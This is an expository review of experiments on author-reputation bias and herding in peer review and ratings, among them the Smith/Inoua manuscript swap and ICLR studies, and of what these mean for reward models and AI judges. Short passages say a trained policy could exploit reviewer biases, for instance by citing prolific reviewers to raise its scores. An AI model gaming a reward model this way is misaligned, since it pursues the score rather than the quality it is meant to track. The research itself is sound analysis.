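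Stelmakh and colleagues propose an alternative, the disagreement test, that needs no estimate of quality. It uses the papers that received opposite recommendations from a reviewer who saw the authors' names and one who didn't. If names don't matter, the reviewer who saw them should be the favorable one as often for famous authors' papers as for others. Both reviewers read the same paper, so a difference in quality between the two groups of papers cannot by itself produce a false alarm. Stelmakh and colleagues also propose a different experimental setup to deal with bidding and the way conferences assign papers.

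They do not claim that the WSDM reviewers were unbiased. The published factors are probably too high if famous authors submitted better papers, but they could also be too low, because the manuscripts themselves carried no names and some reviewers in the single-blind group may have paid little attention to who wrote them.

Uchida's experiment at Cosyne, a computational neuroscience conference, avoids most of these problems. She assigned submissions to reviewers at random within each subfield, without bidding, and compared scores given with and without names on the same submissions. Applicants from top-20 institutions scored 0.79 points higher on a 10-point scale than those from lower-ranked ones when reviewers could see names, and 0.54 points higher when they could not. About two thirds of the gap therefore did not depend on showing the names, so treating the whole gap as bias would have greatly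 overestimated the bias.

Names had more effect on the gap between students and senior applicants. Students scored 0.53 points lower than senior applicants with names shown and 0.18 points lower when she hid them. The students' scores barely moved, averaging 5.73 with names and 5.74 without. Senior applicants averaged 6.26 with names and 5.92 without, so nearly all of the change was a bonus for seniority. The results were similar for the 83 percent of submissions that she could not find online, so identity leaks are unlikely to explain them.

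### One manuscript under two real names

Huber and colleagues went further by keeping the paper constant. Its authors were Vernon Smith, a 2002 Nobel laureate in economics with 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42. Both worked at Chapman University, so changing the named author did not change the affiliation. Nobody had posted or presented the paper, so reviewers could not look it up. The editor of the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance* invited more than 3,300 researchers to review it and received 534 reports.

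An author's name can affect who agrees to review a paper as well as how they judge it. To separate these effects, Huber and colleagues used five conditions. In three, the invitation did not name an author, and reviewers first saw a name, if any, on the manuscript. In the other two, the invitation named the author.

| Name in invitation | Name on manuscript | Reports | Reject | Accept or minor revision |
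|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Inoua | 101 | 65% | 10% |
| None | None | 110 | 48% | 24% |
| None | Smith | 102 | 23% | 59% |
| Inoua | Inoua | 114 | 52% | 18% |
| Smith | Smith | 107 | 19% | 51% |

The figures of 65, 48 and 23 percent come from the first three rows, which contain 313 reports. These reviewers agreed to review the paper before they could know who wrote it, so the name cannot have attracted friendlier reviewers. Reviewers who saw Smith's name also gave higher marks on all six of the journal's standard questions, including whether the information was new and whether the data supported the conclusions.

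Researchers were also more willing to review the paper when the invitation named Smith. Among those who answered, 38.5 percent accepted when it named Smith, 30.7 percent when it named nobody and 28.5 percent when it named Inoua. The difference between the last two figures is not statistically significant.

Reviewers who knew Inoua was the author when they agreed to review the paper recommended rejection less often than those who learned his name later. Their rejection rate was 52 percent, not significantly different from the 48 percent for the anonymous version. Some journals name the author in the invitation. At these journals, an unknown author may therefore lose little compared with anonymous review, while a famous one still gains a great deal. The bias in their reviews would mostly favor famous authors, and a reward model trained on those reviews could learn to do the same without visibly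 penalizing newcomers.

Friendship is an unlikely explanation, since few of the reviewers can have known Smith personally. They also could not win his favor, because he never learned who they were. Huber and colleagues think that reviewers generalized from Smith's earlier work to this paper, a *halo effect*, but they cannot confirm this with their data.

The experiment has other limits. It used one paper in one field, and reviewers knew that their reports would be used in a study of peer review, though not how it was designed. Huber and colleagues also point out that Inoua is dark-skinned and Smith light-skinned, so racial prejudice may have contributed. But this would not easily explain why reviewers judged the paper so much more favorably with Smith's name than with no name.

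### Weak effects and surviving disparities

Nielsen and colleagues ran a much larger swap test and found that the author's listed university had almost no effect on ratings. They gave each of 4,147 scientists one abstract from the scientist's own discipline. The listed author worked at an elite American university such as Harvard or Stanford, a lower-status American university, or a lower-status university in another country. Participants rated the abstract's originality, credibility, significance and clarity, for a total between 4 and 20 points.

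Across the six disciplines, any average effect of university or country on this total was probably smaller than 0.3 points. Nielsen and colleagues also asked participants whether they would open the full paper and whether they would accept the abstract for a selective conference. Two of the 36 comparisons within disciplines were statistically significant, about as many as chance alone would produce. In one of those two, political scientists were less willing to accept an abstract from an elite university, the opposite of a bias toward prestige.

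The estimates for the two yes-or-no questions are less precise. They are consistent with an elite affiliation multiplying the odds of a favorable answer by as much as 1.35, which could still matter over a career. Only about 7 percent of the scientists whom Nielsen and colleagues reached took part, and those most impressed by prestige may have chosen not to. The ratings also had no consequences for anyone.

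In *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, Pleskac and colleagues (2025) describe a field experiment with real consequences. They studied 530 submissions to a conference on judgment and decision making. Each submission was an abstract of about 600 words and received at least three single-blind and three double-blind reviews, according to the study's supplement, *Single- vs. double-blind review*.

The two systems agreed on only 40 percent of the top-rated submissions. This is poor agreement, because the conference had room for 108 talks and two random selections of that size would overlap by about 20 percent. But the names may not explain most of the disagreement, since two panels working under identical rules would also disagree. Uchida estimated the size of this ordinary disagreement at Cosyne, where switching from single-blind to double-blind scores would replace 30 percent of the accepted papers.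 She attributes about 25 of those 30 percentage points to the quirks of individual reviewers.

Showing reviewers the authors' names helped submissions with more senior coauthors and those whose first author was a PhD student or research scientist. It hurt Asian first authors relative to white ones. Male first authors received slightly higher ratings whether names were shown or hidden, and if anything their advantage was larger when names were hidden. With names hidden, the gap must have another cause, perhaps differences in the submissions or reviewers guessing the author's gender.

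These findings are tentative. Pleskac and colleagues examined many characteristics at once, and according to the supplement, the differences between systems by gender, by race and for senior coauthors are no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Visible names also helped student first authors here, whereas Uchida found that they put students at a disadvantage at Cosyne. Reviewers in one field may want to encourage students while those in another doubt them, so even the sign of b can differ between two sets of ratings.

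The names added little useful information. Ratings from both systems predicted eventual publication about equally well, as they did at Cosyne. Among submissions that became talks, neither kind of rating predicted how good the talk was or how many people came. The conference had already filtered out the low-rated submissions, which left less variation to predict.

Smirnova and colleagues studied a policy at IOP Publishing, a physics publisher, that encouraged authors to remove their names but did not check whether they did. The policy began at different times across 57 journals, so they could compare journals before and after the change, using 156,015 submissions. For first authors with no previous citations, positive reviews rose by 2.4 percent and acceptances by 5.6 percent. Acceptances fell by 4.6 percent for those with 1 to 100 citations. The 2.2 percent fall for the most-cited authors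 was too small to distinguish from chance, perhaps because only 19 percent of them removed their names. Many authors in the other groups also kept their names on, so these figures understate the effect of complete blinding.

### Why the estimates differ

Odds make the results easier to compare, although the outcomes are not identical. The figure for Huber and colleagues is for avoiding a recommendation to reject. Blank's figure comes from the recalculation by Tomkins and colleagues.

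| Experiment | Cue | Factor by which the cue multiplies the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Huber and colleagues | Nobel laureate, against no name | 3.2 |
| Okike and colleagues | Two past presidents of the profession's academy, against no names | 3.1 |
| Tomkins and colleagues | Famous author | 1.6 |
| Tomkins and colleagues | Top-50 university | 1.6 |
| Blank | Top-50 institution | 1.0 |
| Nielsen and colleagues | Higher-status university or country | 0.9 to 1.05 |

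The strength of the cue explains much of this pattern. A Nobel laureate writing in his own field is about as strong a cue as possible, and Okike's two surgeons had led their profession's academy. By contrast, WSDM's definition of fame included 57 people, many of whom an ordinary reviewer might not have recognized.

Personal fame also seems to matter more than institutional fame. Huber and colleagues held the university constant and found that the author's fame had a huge effect. Nielsen and colleagues varied the university, using the names of researchers from unrelated disciplines whom few participants would have known, and found almost no effect. This makes sense if reviewers treat names as evidence, because they can infer more about Smith's ability from his own record than from an affiliation with Harvard, which employs thousands of researchers of varying ability. But in the only experiment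 in the table that measured both kinds of fame, at WSDM, the factors were almost the same, and those estimates are open to the objections of Stelmakh and colleagues.

The difference between abstracts and full papers is a less convincing explanation. If reviewers use reputation to fill gaps in their knowledge, it should matter most when they have little to read. But the effects were weakest for the abstracts in Nielsen's experiment and strongest for Huber's full manuscript. Nielsen and colleagues also cite a study of 13,000 abstracts submitted to the American Heart Association, in which visible names gave a relative advantage to American authors and to prestigious American institutions. Those reviewers were choosing what the conference would accept, while Nielsen's participants were answering a survey, so the stakes may matter more than the length of the text. Nielsen and colleagues suggest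 that the effects might be larger in real evaluations.

The effect of a name also depends on the manuscript. Huber's reviewers who saw no name were almost evenly split on whether to reject the paper, so a name could easily change the decision. If a cue multiplies the odds of a favorable verdict by 3.2, it raises a 50 percent chance to 76 percent, but a 5 percent chance only to 14 percent. In preference data, the same cue would change the most labels in comparisons between works of nearly equal quality.

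## Experiments on judges who know other people's verdicts

Other judges' opinions can sway a judge who has never heard of the author. *Herding* means following other people's choices instead of relying on one's own information. It is hard to detect in ordinary data, since a song may have many downloads simply because it is good.

### Download counts in parallel worlds

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built an online music market with 48 songs by unknown bands. The 14,341 participants, most of whom came from a website for teenagers, could listen to songs, rate them and download them. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. Salganik and colleagues randomly assigned the others to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each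 song. Every world started with zero downloads, so each song's popularity developed separately in each world.

In all eight worlds, downloads were more concentrated on the popular songs than in the group that saw no counts. The hits also varied from world to world. A song's share of downloads differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the group without counts. Salganik and colleagues used a song's popularity in that group as the measure of its quality. By this measure, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could have almost any level of success.

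In a second version of the experiment, the worlds listed songs in order of popularity instead of in a randomly arranged grid. Success became more unequal and less predictable. Salganik and colleagues attribute this to a stronger social signal, but part of the change may have occurred because people tend to click on whatever is at the top of a list.

A follow-up experiment, *Leading the Herd astray*, showed 12,207 participants an inverted popularity ranking. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

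Anyone who saw only one of the eight worlds would have found a lot of agreement about the best songs and might have taken it as evidence of quality. Ratings collected for training usually come from only one such world.

### A random first vote

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, ran their experiment on a news site where users vote comments up or down. Over five months, they gave 4,049 randomly chosen comments an up-vote and 1,942 a down-vote, and left 95,290 alone, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*. The next person to see an up-voted comment was 32 percent more likely to vote it up, and those comments' final scores were 25 percent higher on average. Down-votes attracted more down-votes, but also extra up-votes from users who seemed to be correcting them, and the two roughly cancelled out.

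Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, concludes that changed opinions account for at least part of the effect of the manipulated votes. He explains that these votes brought in more voters but also changed the proportion of up-votes within groups of users. Drawing more attention to a comment could have raised its score without changing anyone's opinion, since people on the site mostly voted up anyway. MIT News reports that up-votes led to herding on stories about politics, culture and business, but not on those about economics, IT or general news. There is no obvious reason why business stories would produce herding and economics stories would not.

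Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, studied 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments on Reddit and got results that partly conflict with those of Muchnik and colleagues. A random up-vote raised the final score of posts by 11 percent on average but had no clear effect on the average score of comments. A random down-vote lowered the scores of posts by 5 percent and comments by 37 percent, with no sign of the correction that Muchnik and colleagues had found. This may be because the two sites rank comments differently. Reddit sorts them by score, so a down-vote also moves a comment to where fewer people will read it and correct the vote. The averages also depend heavily on a few very high scores, and some of the paper's other tests did detect an effect of up-votes on comments.

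### Rejections and citations

Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *Prior and Prejudice*, tested whether earlier verdicts also influence reviewers of scientific papers, who have more reason to think hard than people voting on a news site. They asked students and recent graduates, mostly from top American universities, to review one paper each as a tryout for the reviewer pool of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. A random half of the reviewers were told, in a checklist on the first page, that NeurIPS, a similar conference, had rejected the paper.

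The 133 reviewers assessed 19 papers. Those who saw the notice gave scores 0.78 points lower on a 10-point scale, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 1.30. They also gave lower marks for quality, clarity and significance. The drop in marks for originality was smaller and not statistically significant. Reviewers were equally confident with and without the notice.

A rejection is some evidence of a paper's quality, so a lower overall score could be reasonable. The lower clarity score is harder to defend, because reviewers can see how clearly a paper is written. Stelmakh and colleagues warn against generalizing the results to senior reviewers. But they estimate that about 35 percent of ICML's reviewers in 2020 were fairly junior, and every submission had at least one of them.

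Authors who cite a reviewer's work also give a kind of verdict on that reviewer. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2022), in *Cite-seeing and Reviewing*, compared the scores that cited and uncited reviewers gave the same papers at two conferences with double-blind review. They could not randomize the citations, so this evidence is weaker than evidence from an experiment. After they adjusted for the reviewers' expertise, seniority and interest in the paper, cited reviewers scored papers 0.23 points higher on a 5-point scale at EC 2021, a conference on economics and computation. For ICML 2020, the estimated differences from two methods were 0.16 and 0.42 points on a 6-point scale. All three estimates are statistically significant.

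Reviewers might have had a good reason to mark down a paper that ignored their relevant work. Stelmakh and colleagues removed such cases from two of the three analyses, and estimate that they made up only about 5 percent of the reviews by uncited reviewers in the third. A harder problem is that reviewers whose work a paper builds on may honestly think that kind of work is more valuable.

If the effect is real, a policy could exploit it more easily than the bias against rejected papers, because citations appear in a manuscript and past rejections normally don't. The policy could learn to cite people who review a lot.

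### Seeing other reviewers' scores

In *Social Influence among Experts*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues recruited 277 faculty members at American medical schools to review 47 research proposals for small awards. After scoring a proposal from 1 to 8, reviewers saw a range of scores, such as "2-5", supposedly from other reviewers. The researchers had invented these scores and placed the whole range above or below the reviewer's own score.

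Reviewers changed their scores in 47 percent of 393 reviews. In 30 control reviews, where reviewers saw only their own scores again, nobody changed anything. All but one of the changes went toward the invented scores, usually by a single point. But Teplitskiy and colleagues calculated that only about a third of the winners would have kept their places under the revised scores.

Two of the manipulations made no detectable difference. Reviewers changed their scores in 48 percent of cases when the other scores supposedly came from their own discipline and in 46 percent when they supposedly came from another. Reviewers who had given middling scores were about equally likely to raise or lower them.

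At the ends of the scale, reviewers lowered very good scores 64 percent of the time but raised very bad ones only 24 percent of the time. The invented scores could differ from these reviewers' own in only one direction, so this comparison is not randomized, and harsh reviewers may be more stubborn. Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021) followed up with two experiments involving 369 evaluators in *Conservatism Gets Funded?* and found that harsher scores from others lowered evaluators' scores by more than kinder scores raised them.

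Women changed their scores about 13 percentage points more often than men, and the most-cited tenth of reviewers did so about 24 points less often than the rest. Reviewers did not know who the other reviewers were, so deference to famous colleagues cannot explain these differences. The pattern still gives highly cited reviewers more weight, because they change their scores less often.

A reviewer may be right to change a score, because disagreement from several colleagues is a good reason to reconsider. Reviewers may also have changed their scores without changing their opinions, because grant reviewers usually work toward a consensus, as Stelmakh and colleagues point out.

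### The first speaker and the first score

Reviewers at many conferences discuss a paper after writing their reviews, and the first speaker might have too much influence. In *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020) tested this on 1,544 ICML submissions, chosen because they were likely to be borderline and their reviewers disagreed. For a random half, the organizers asked the most positive reviewer to open the discussion and later asked the most negative one to join in. For the other half, they reversed the order.

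Reviewers mostly cooperated, so the first speaker's initial score averaged 4.03 out of 6 in the group with positive first speakers and 2.76 in the group with negative ones. ICML accepted 21 percent of the papers in the positive group and 25 percent in the negative group. The difference was not statistically significant, and herding would have produced a difference in the opposite direction. At the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval, a positive first speaker would raise the acceptance rate by only about one percentage point.

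The null result is convincing for the order of speaking, but it doesn't show that reviewers ignore each other's verdicts, because they could all read the other reviews before anyone spoke. In both groups, reviewers moved toward the average of the initial scores. The average barely changed, while the spread of scores fell by about a fifth.

Reviewers might also stick too closely to their own first score. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, gave 108 researchers a fake paper whose main results were in an animated graph. Some saw the graph frozen on a frame that made the results look much weaker. After scoring the paper, these reviewers were told the freeze was a technical error, saw the full animation and could revise their scores. Their revised scores were no lower than those of reviewers who had seen the working graph from the start. But the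 frozen graph had lowered overall scores only modestly (p = 0.058), so the experiment could have missed a partial effect.

Real reviewers rarely get such clear evidence that they were wrong. Liu and colleagues cite an analysis of a 2018 language-processing conference in which authors' replies had only a marginal influence on final scores. The final scores depended mostly on the reviewer's initial score and how far it was from the other reviewers' scores.

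Agreement after a discussion is weak evidence that the reviewers found the right answer. According to Stelmakh and colleagues, Hofer and others found in 2000 that when pairs of reviewers discussed the quality of medical care, agreement increased within pairs but not between different pairs. The music market experiment had the same pattern, with agreement inside each world and disagreement between worlds.

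### How many independent votes?

Suppose that n judges score a work, and that each score misses the true quality by an error with variance σ². If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of the average score is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar r) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big(1 + (n-1)\rho\big)$$

With independent errors it would be σ²/n. The panel is therefore only as informative as a smaller number of independent judges:

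$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Ten judges whose verdicts have a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.3 are equivalent to 10 / 3.7, or about 2.7, independent votes. Adding more judges soon helps very little, because the equivalent number of independent votes can never exceed 1/ρ.

| Judges | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

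In the formula, ρ is the correlation between judges' errors, not between their scores. Scores will also be correlated if the judges all recognize good work. So the correlation of 0.38 between double-blind reviewers' scores at WSDM can't be used for ρ. Estimating ρ requires an independent measure of quality.

Errors can be correlated even if judges never communicate. If all of them add 0.5 points per unit of prestige, as in the earlier model, and their individual noise has variance 1, then ρ = 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2, and ten judges are worth 3.6 independent ones. Shared training also tends to produce correlated judgments in well-established fields (Boudreau 2026, *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*).

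AI judges on a panel also make correlated errors. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.36 among 21 AI judges that checked online product data, which makes them equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a different model helps more than adding another prompt for the same one. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found between 2.2 and 2.5 effective votes among nine models on three language-reasoning datasets. On two of these, the best single model clearly beat the panel, whereas the panel in *SynthAVE* beat each of its members. A panel with few effective votes can still be useful, but near-unanimity among its judges is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

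When judges see each other's verdicts, the damage depends on how they respond. Suppose nine judges each give a score halfway between their own opinion and that of a tenth judge who went first. The first opinion then makes up 55 percent of the average, which is only as precise as an average of 3.1 independent scores. If the first judge alone favors famous universities, copying raises the bias in the average from 10 to 55 percent of that judge's bias. A reward model trained on these scores could learn to favor signs of prestige in the text, whereas an early score that was high or low by chance would mostly add noise.

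Suppose instead that all ten judges score independently and then move halfway toward the group's average. The average stays the same, so it loses no information, but the spread is halved. Someone who estimated reliability from the spread would think the average was as reliable as one from 40 independent judges. The ICML discussions resembled a milder version of this case.

The standard Bradley–Terry loss treats comparisons as independent, so ten copied votes affect the reward model as much as ten votes made separately. Developers who collect their own ratings can record each judge's score before revealing anyone else's, but public records may include only final scores. For example, Zhao and colleagues analyze final ICLR 2026 ratings, which reviewers could revise after reading the authors' responses and discussing the paper.

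## The public review records of a machine-learning conference

ICLR, the conference whose reviews served as training data for *CycleResearcher*, keeps unusually complete public records. When reviewing ends, it publishes both the accepted and rejected papers and reveals who wrote them. Researchers can therefore compare accepted and rejected papers that received the same scores, and look up what became of each.

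Reviewers don't see the authors' names, but authors may post a preprint, a public version with their names on it, before the review starts. This can reveal to reviewers who wrote some of the papers, which allows a rough comparison of reviewing with and without names.

### The switch to double-blind review

ICLR switched to double-blind review for its 2018 conference, so reviewers could no longer see authors' names. *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (Sun, Danfa and Teplitskiy, 2021) ranked each year's papers by their authors' citation counts. Between 2017 and 2018, review scores fell significantly for the top third of papers but not for the other two thirds. Acceptance rates hardly changed, perhaps because many papers in the top third scored well above the acceptance threshold anyway.

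This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a significant drop in one group and a nonsignificant drop in another don't show that the drops differed. Sun and colleagues tested for a difference with a linear model and found no significant one (p = 0.68). In that model, scores fell by about 0.30 points for the most-cited authors and 0.20 points for the least-cited. Most of the drop was therefore common to both groups, and anything else that changed between the two years could have contributed to it.

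Sun and colleagues also found that papers rejected in 2018 collected fewer citations over two years than papers rejected in 2017, which suggests that double-blind reviewers were better at spotting weak papers. But the share of papers that first appeared online after the decision also rose from 12 to 55 percent, and a paper that first appears with a public rejection may attract fewer readers.

A change of rating scale had a larger measured effect. In 2020, ICLR replaced its ten possible scores with four. Sun and colleagues estimate that the gap in acceptance rates between the most-cited and least-cited authors then shrank from 30 to 18 percentage points. They suggest that a coarse scale leaves less room for a small bonus to highly cited authors. This is also a before-and-after comparison, so it has the same weakness.

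### Preprints as identity leaks

Without a leak, reviewers usually can't identify a paper's authors. Le Goues, Brun and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review*, asked reviewers at three software conferences to guess who wrote the papers, and 74 to 90 percent of the reviews contained no correct guess.

A preprint makes it much easier for reviewers to identify a paper's authors. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) ran an anonymous survey at ICML and EC in 2021, and more than a third of the reviewers who answered said they had searched online for a paper they were reviewing. Others had already seen the preprint. Of the preprints they were asked about, ICML reviewers had seen about 11 percent of those from top-10 institutions and 7 percent of the rest.

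Bharadhwaj, Turpin and colleagues (2020) found that ICLR papers by well-known authors were accepted more often if the authors had posted them as preprints, but they stressed that this was only a correlation. Authors may simply post their best work.

Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the two explanations. They matched 1,486 ICLR submissions posted early as preprints with unposted papers on similar topics whose authors had similar standing. Before any correction for quality, early posting seemed to raise the chance of acceptance by about 10 percentage points. But the posted papers also received about twice as many citations as their matches, so they were probably better. Elazar and colleagues therefore subtracted the posted papers' citation advantage from their acceptance advantage. This left an effect of less than 4 points in seven of nine versions of the analysis, and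 in four of the nine the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The subtraction works only if early posting doesn't attract citations by itself. Elazar and colleagues made this assumption more plausible by counting citations from the day each paper first appeared, but nobody can check it with these data. If posting does attract citations, they subtracted too much.

### Ratings with and without a preprint

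The effect of posting a preprint is a reputation bias only if posting helps famous authors more than unknown ones. Zhao and colleagues tested this in *Who Pays for Open Review?* with over 18,000 submissions to ICLR 2026. They called a paper "open" if a preprint appeared before reviewing started, and "blind" if none appeared before the decisions. Of the 13,726 papers that received a decision, 5,189 were open and 6,700 were blind. They set aside the other 1,837, whose preprints appeared in between.

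Let c be the author's reputation, c̄ the average reputation of all authors, and q̄(c) the average quality of papers by authors with reputation c. Zhao and colleagues assume that a reviewer who can't see the reputation treats it as average. In the notation used earlier for contaminated ratings, the expected rating is

$$\text{blind: } \; \bar q(c) + b\,\bar c \qquad\qquad \text{open: } \; \bar q(c) + b\,c$$

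In the blind group, ratings rise with reputation only because reputable authors write better papers. In the open group, they rise by a further b points per unit of reputation. Subtracting the blind slope from the open slope therefore gives b, provided q̄(c) is the same in both groups.

The model also assumes that visible names help authors with above-average reputations and hurt the others. This did not hold at Cosyne, where visible names helped senior applicants without hurting students.

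Zhao and colleagues mainly measured reputation by sorting institutions into ten tiers, from the world's ten highest-ranked universities and the leading AI companies down to unranked institutions. A paper usually has several authors, so they combined its authors' tiers in three ways. The slopes are in rating points per tier, and ratings run from 0 to 10.

| Reputation of a paper | Blind slope | Open slope | Difference (b) | p |
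|---|---|---|---|---|
| First author's | 0.042 | 0.049 | 0.007 | 0.306 |
| Most reputable author's | 0.057 | 0.072 | 0.015 | 0.041 |
| Average of all authors | 0.050 | 0.071 | 0.021 | 0.008 |

The differences are small, adding up to between 0.06 and 0.19 points from the bottom tier to the top. Only two of the three are statistically significant, and only the last would remain so after a standard correction for making three tests. Four other measures of reputation, such as citation counts, showed differences in the same direction, but Zhao and colleagues did not test those differences because the data covered too few authors.

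Most of the relationship between reputation and ratings doesn't depend on a preprint. Even when reputation is averaged over all authors, the blind slope is 70 percent of the open one, close to the two thirds that Uchida found at Cosyne.

The effect of reputation was largest near the acceptance line. Zhao and colleagues measured reputation by each paper's most reputable author. They estimated that being one tier higher added 0.2 percentage points to an open paper's chance of reaching an average rating of 2.0, 2.5 points to its chance of reaching 4.5, and 0.3 points to its chance of reaching 7.0. As they point out, even a constant bonus would move the most papers across a line where many papers are close to it, so this pattern doesn't mean that reviewers rely more on names when a paper is borderline. The blind papers followed a similar pattern, with the effect peaking at a rating of about 3.5.

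Zhao and colleagues describe the ratings as final, recorded after reviewers had discussed the papers. But ICLR (2026) reset all scores to their pre-discussion values because a software bug had exposed the names of authors and reviewers. The reset probably helps the study. The bug appeared only when the discussion began, so it could not have influenced the restored scores, which reviewers gave before seeing the authors' replies.

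### AI reviewers told about the author

The papers that reputable authors post may differ from the ones they hold back, so Zhao and colleagues also ran a swap test. They had five AI models rate 600 of the submissions four times each, once with no information about the author and once each with an author of low, middle and high reputation. The low version described "a less established researcher with limited prior publications", and the high version described a well-known senior researcher with over 100,000 citations.

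In four of the five models, all but GPT-5.6 Sol, scores were between 0.2 and 0.6 points higher for the high reputation than for the low one. The difference was 0.5 points for Claude Opus 5.

These effects are large relative to the narrow range of scores the models gave. Papers that human reviewers had rated 2.7 on average received between 4.3 and 5.6 from the models, and papers that humans had rated 6.4 received between 5.7 and 6.5. Each model's scores for the two groups therefore differed by at most 2.2 points, so a half-point effect of reputation is at least a fifth of the difference between a poor paper and a good one.

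Giving the models more to read did little to reduce the effect. Averaged over the five models, the difference between high and low reputation was 0.39 points when they read only the abstract, and 0.32 points whether they read the abstract and introduction or the whole main text. The effect also persisted under three sets of instructions, but the average differences in that comparison were only about 0.2 points. One of those three setups was the same as one that had given 0.32, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

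Zhao and colleagues see the simulation as support for their findings about human reviewers. It is good evidence that these AI models respond to a stated reputation, and a developer who uses them as judges should remove author information first. But it is weak evidence about the human reviewers, who saw no line stating 100,000 citations. Even if the AI models are biased, the difference in human ratings could still have come from which papers authors chose to post.

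### Borderline papers with equal scores

At ICLR, an area chair reads the reviews and makes the decision, and one paper can be accepted while another with the same average score is rejected. In *Bias at the Borderline*, Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026) examined whether authors from prestigious institutions get the benefit of the doubt.

Ibrahim and colleagues started with 31,711 submissions from 2019 to 2025. For each year, they found the score at which a paper had an even chance of acceptance, and they kept the 10,416 papers within half a standard deviation of it. Acceptance still rose from about 12 percent at the lower edge of this band to 86 percent at the upper edge, so they also adjusted for the exact score, the field, the year and the paper's length. They counted a paper as less prestigious if none of its authors worked at one of the top 25 computer-science institutions. The records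 lacked affiliations for 2019 and 2020, so the results on prestige cover 2021 to 2025.

Ibrahim and colleagues divided the papers into two halves and analyzed each. At equal scores, the less prestigious papers had an acceptance rate 0.5 percentage points lower in one half and 1.6 points lower in the other. The reviewers' scores showed no significant gap, but any gap within such a narrow band would have to be small. The finding is therefore compatible with the slopes Zhao and colleagues measured across the whole scale.

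Both gaps passed the main significance tests, but a stricter check casts doubt on them. Ibrahim and colleagues shuffled the prestige labels among papers from the same year 9,999 times. Gaps at least as large as the observed one appeared in 67 percent of the shuffles for the first half and 20 percent for the second. The best evidence that the gap is real comes from ICLR 2026, whose data they had not looked at when they registered their plan. The gap that year was 2.8 points, and only 3.3 percent of shuffles produced one at least that large.

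The year was unusual for such a test. According to ICLR, someone had collected author and reviewer names for more than 10,000 papers and circulated them online. The organizers assigned new area chairs, who had to judge how the interrupted discussions would have ended. These chairs had more discretion than usual and another way to learn who the authors were, so the gap may have been larger than in a normal year.

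Earlier studies of ICLR disagree about whether an author's affiliation with a prestigious institution helps or hurts a paper's chances of acceptance. *Analyzing the Machine Learning Conference Review Process* (2020) estimated that having an author at a top-10 institution helped a paper with area chairs by the same amount as an extra 0.15 points in its average score. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Association between author metadata and acceptance*, matched similar borderline papers from 2017 to 2022 and found that those from high-ranking institutions had 0.82 times the odds of acceptance of the others. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.67 to 1.00, so the result is at the edge of statistical significance.

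Different definitions of prestige may explain some of the disagreement. When Ibrahim and colleagues compared the top 10 institutions with all others, the gap nearly disappeared. The top 10 had an advantage of 0.5 points over institutions outside the top 25, while those ranked 11 to 25 had an advantage of 1.7 points. Blank's experiment showed a similar pattern, in which institutions just below the very top benefited most when names were visible.

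At equal scores, less prestigious papers had an acceptance rate 3.4 percentage points lower than more prestigious ones when a preprint had revealed the authors before the decision, and 0.2 points lower when none had. The difference between the two gaps was statistically significant (p = 0.005), but Ibrahim and colleagues had not designated this analysis as confirmatory.

Even the larger gap, 3.4 percentage points, is modest. For a paper with a 50% chance of acceptance, it is equivalent to multiplying the odds by about 1.15, compared with an estimated 1.6 for top universities at WSDM. The gap also seems to conflict with the results of Elazar and colleagues, who found no evidence that early posting helped prestigious institutions more than others. But their estimates for separate groups were too imprecise to rule out a difference of this size.

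The gap gives developers a reason to train on reviewers' scores rather than final decisions, because a decision can add the area chair's bias to the reviewers'. Xin and colleagues keep a pair only if the average scores differ by at least half a point, which helps here by excluding pairs with equal scores.

### Testing for a higher bar

Papers with the same average score can differ in quality. An area chair who reads the paper and the authors' reply may notice merits that the score doesn't reflect. If papers from prestigious institutions have more of these merits, a fair chair would accept them more often than other papers with the same score.

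An *outcome test* is an attempt to distinguish fair decisions from biased ones by checking how the selected candidates do later. If a bank holds one group to a higher standard of creditworthiness, that group's borrowers should repay more often than others. If papers from less prestigious institutions have to be better to get into ICLR, the accepted ones should turn out better than other accepted papers.

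The outcome test's known weakness is called *infra-marginality*. A higher bar affects candidates close to it, but the test averages over everyone above it. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, give the example of a bank that lends to anyone with at least a 50 percent chance of repaying. Borrowers in one group repay 71 percent of the time and those in the other 64 percent, only because the first group has more applicants far above the bar. The test would wrongly indicate that the first group had faced a stricter standard. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, found that infra-marginality can produce misleading results in real data on police stops.

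Gaebler and Goel solve this by requiring a second sign of discrimination, a lower acceptance rate. Suppose a group faces a bar no higher than anyone else's. If it is the stronger group, its acceptance rate will be at least as high as the other group's. If it is the weaker group, its accepted members will do no better than the other group's. Either way, one of the two signs will be missing, so a group that shows both must have faced a higher bar.

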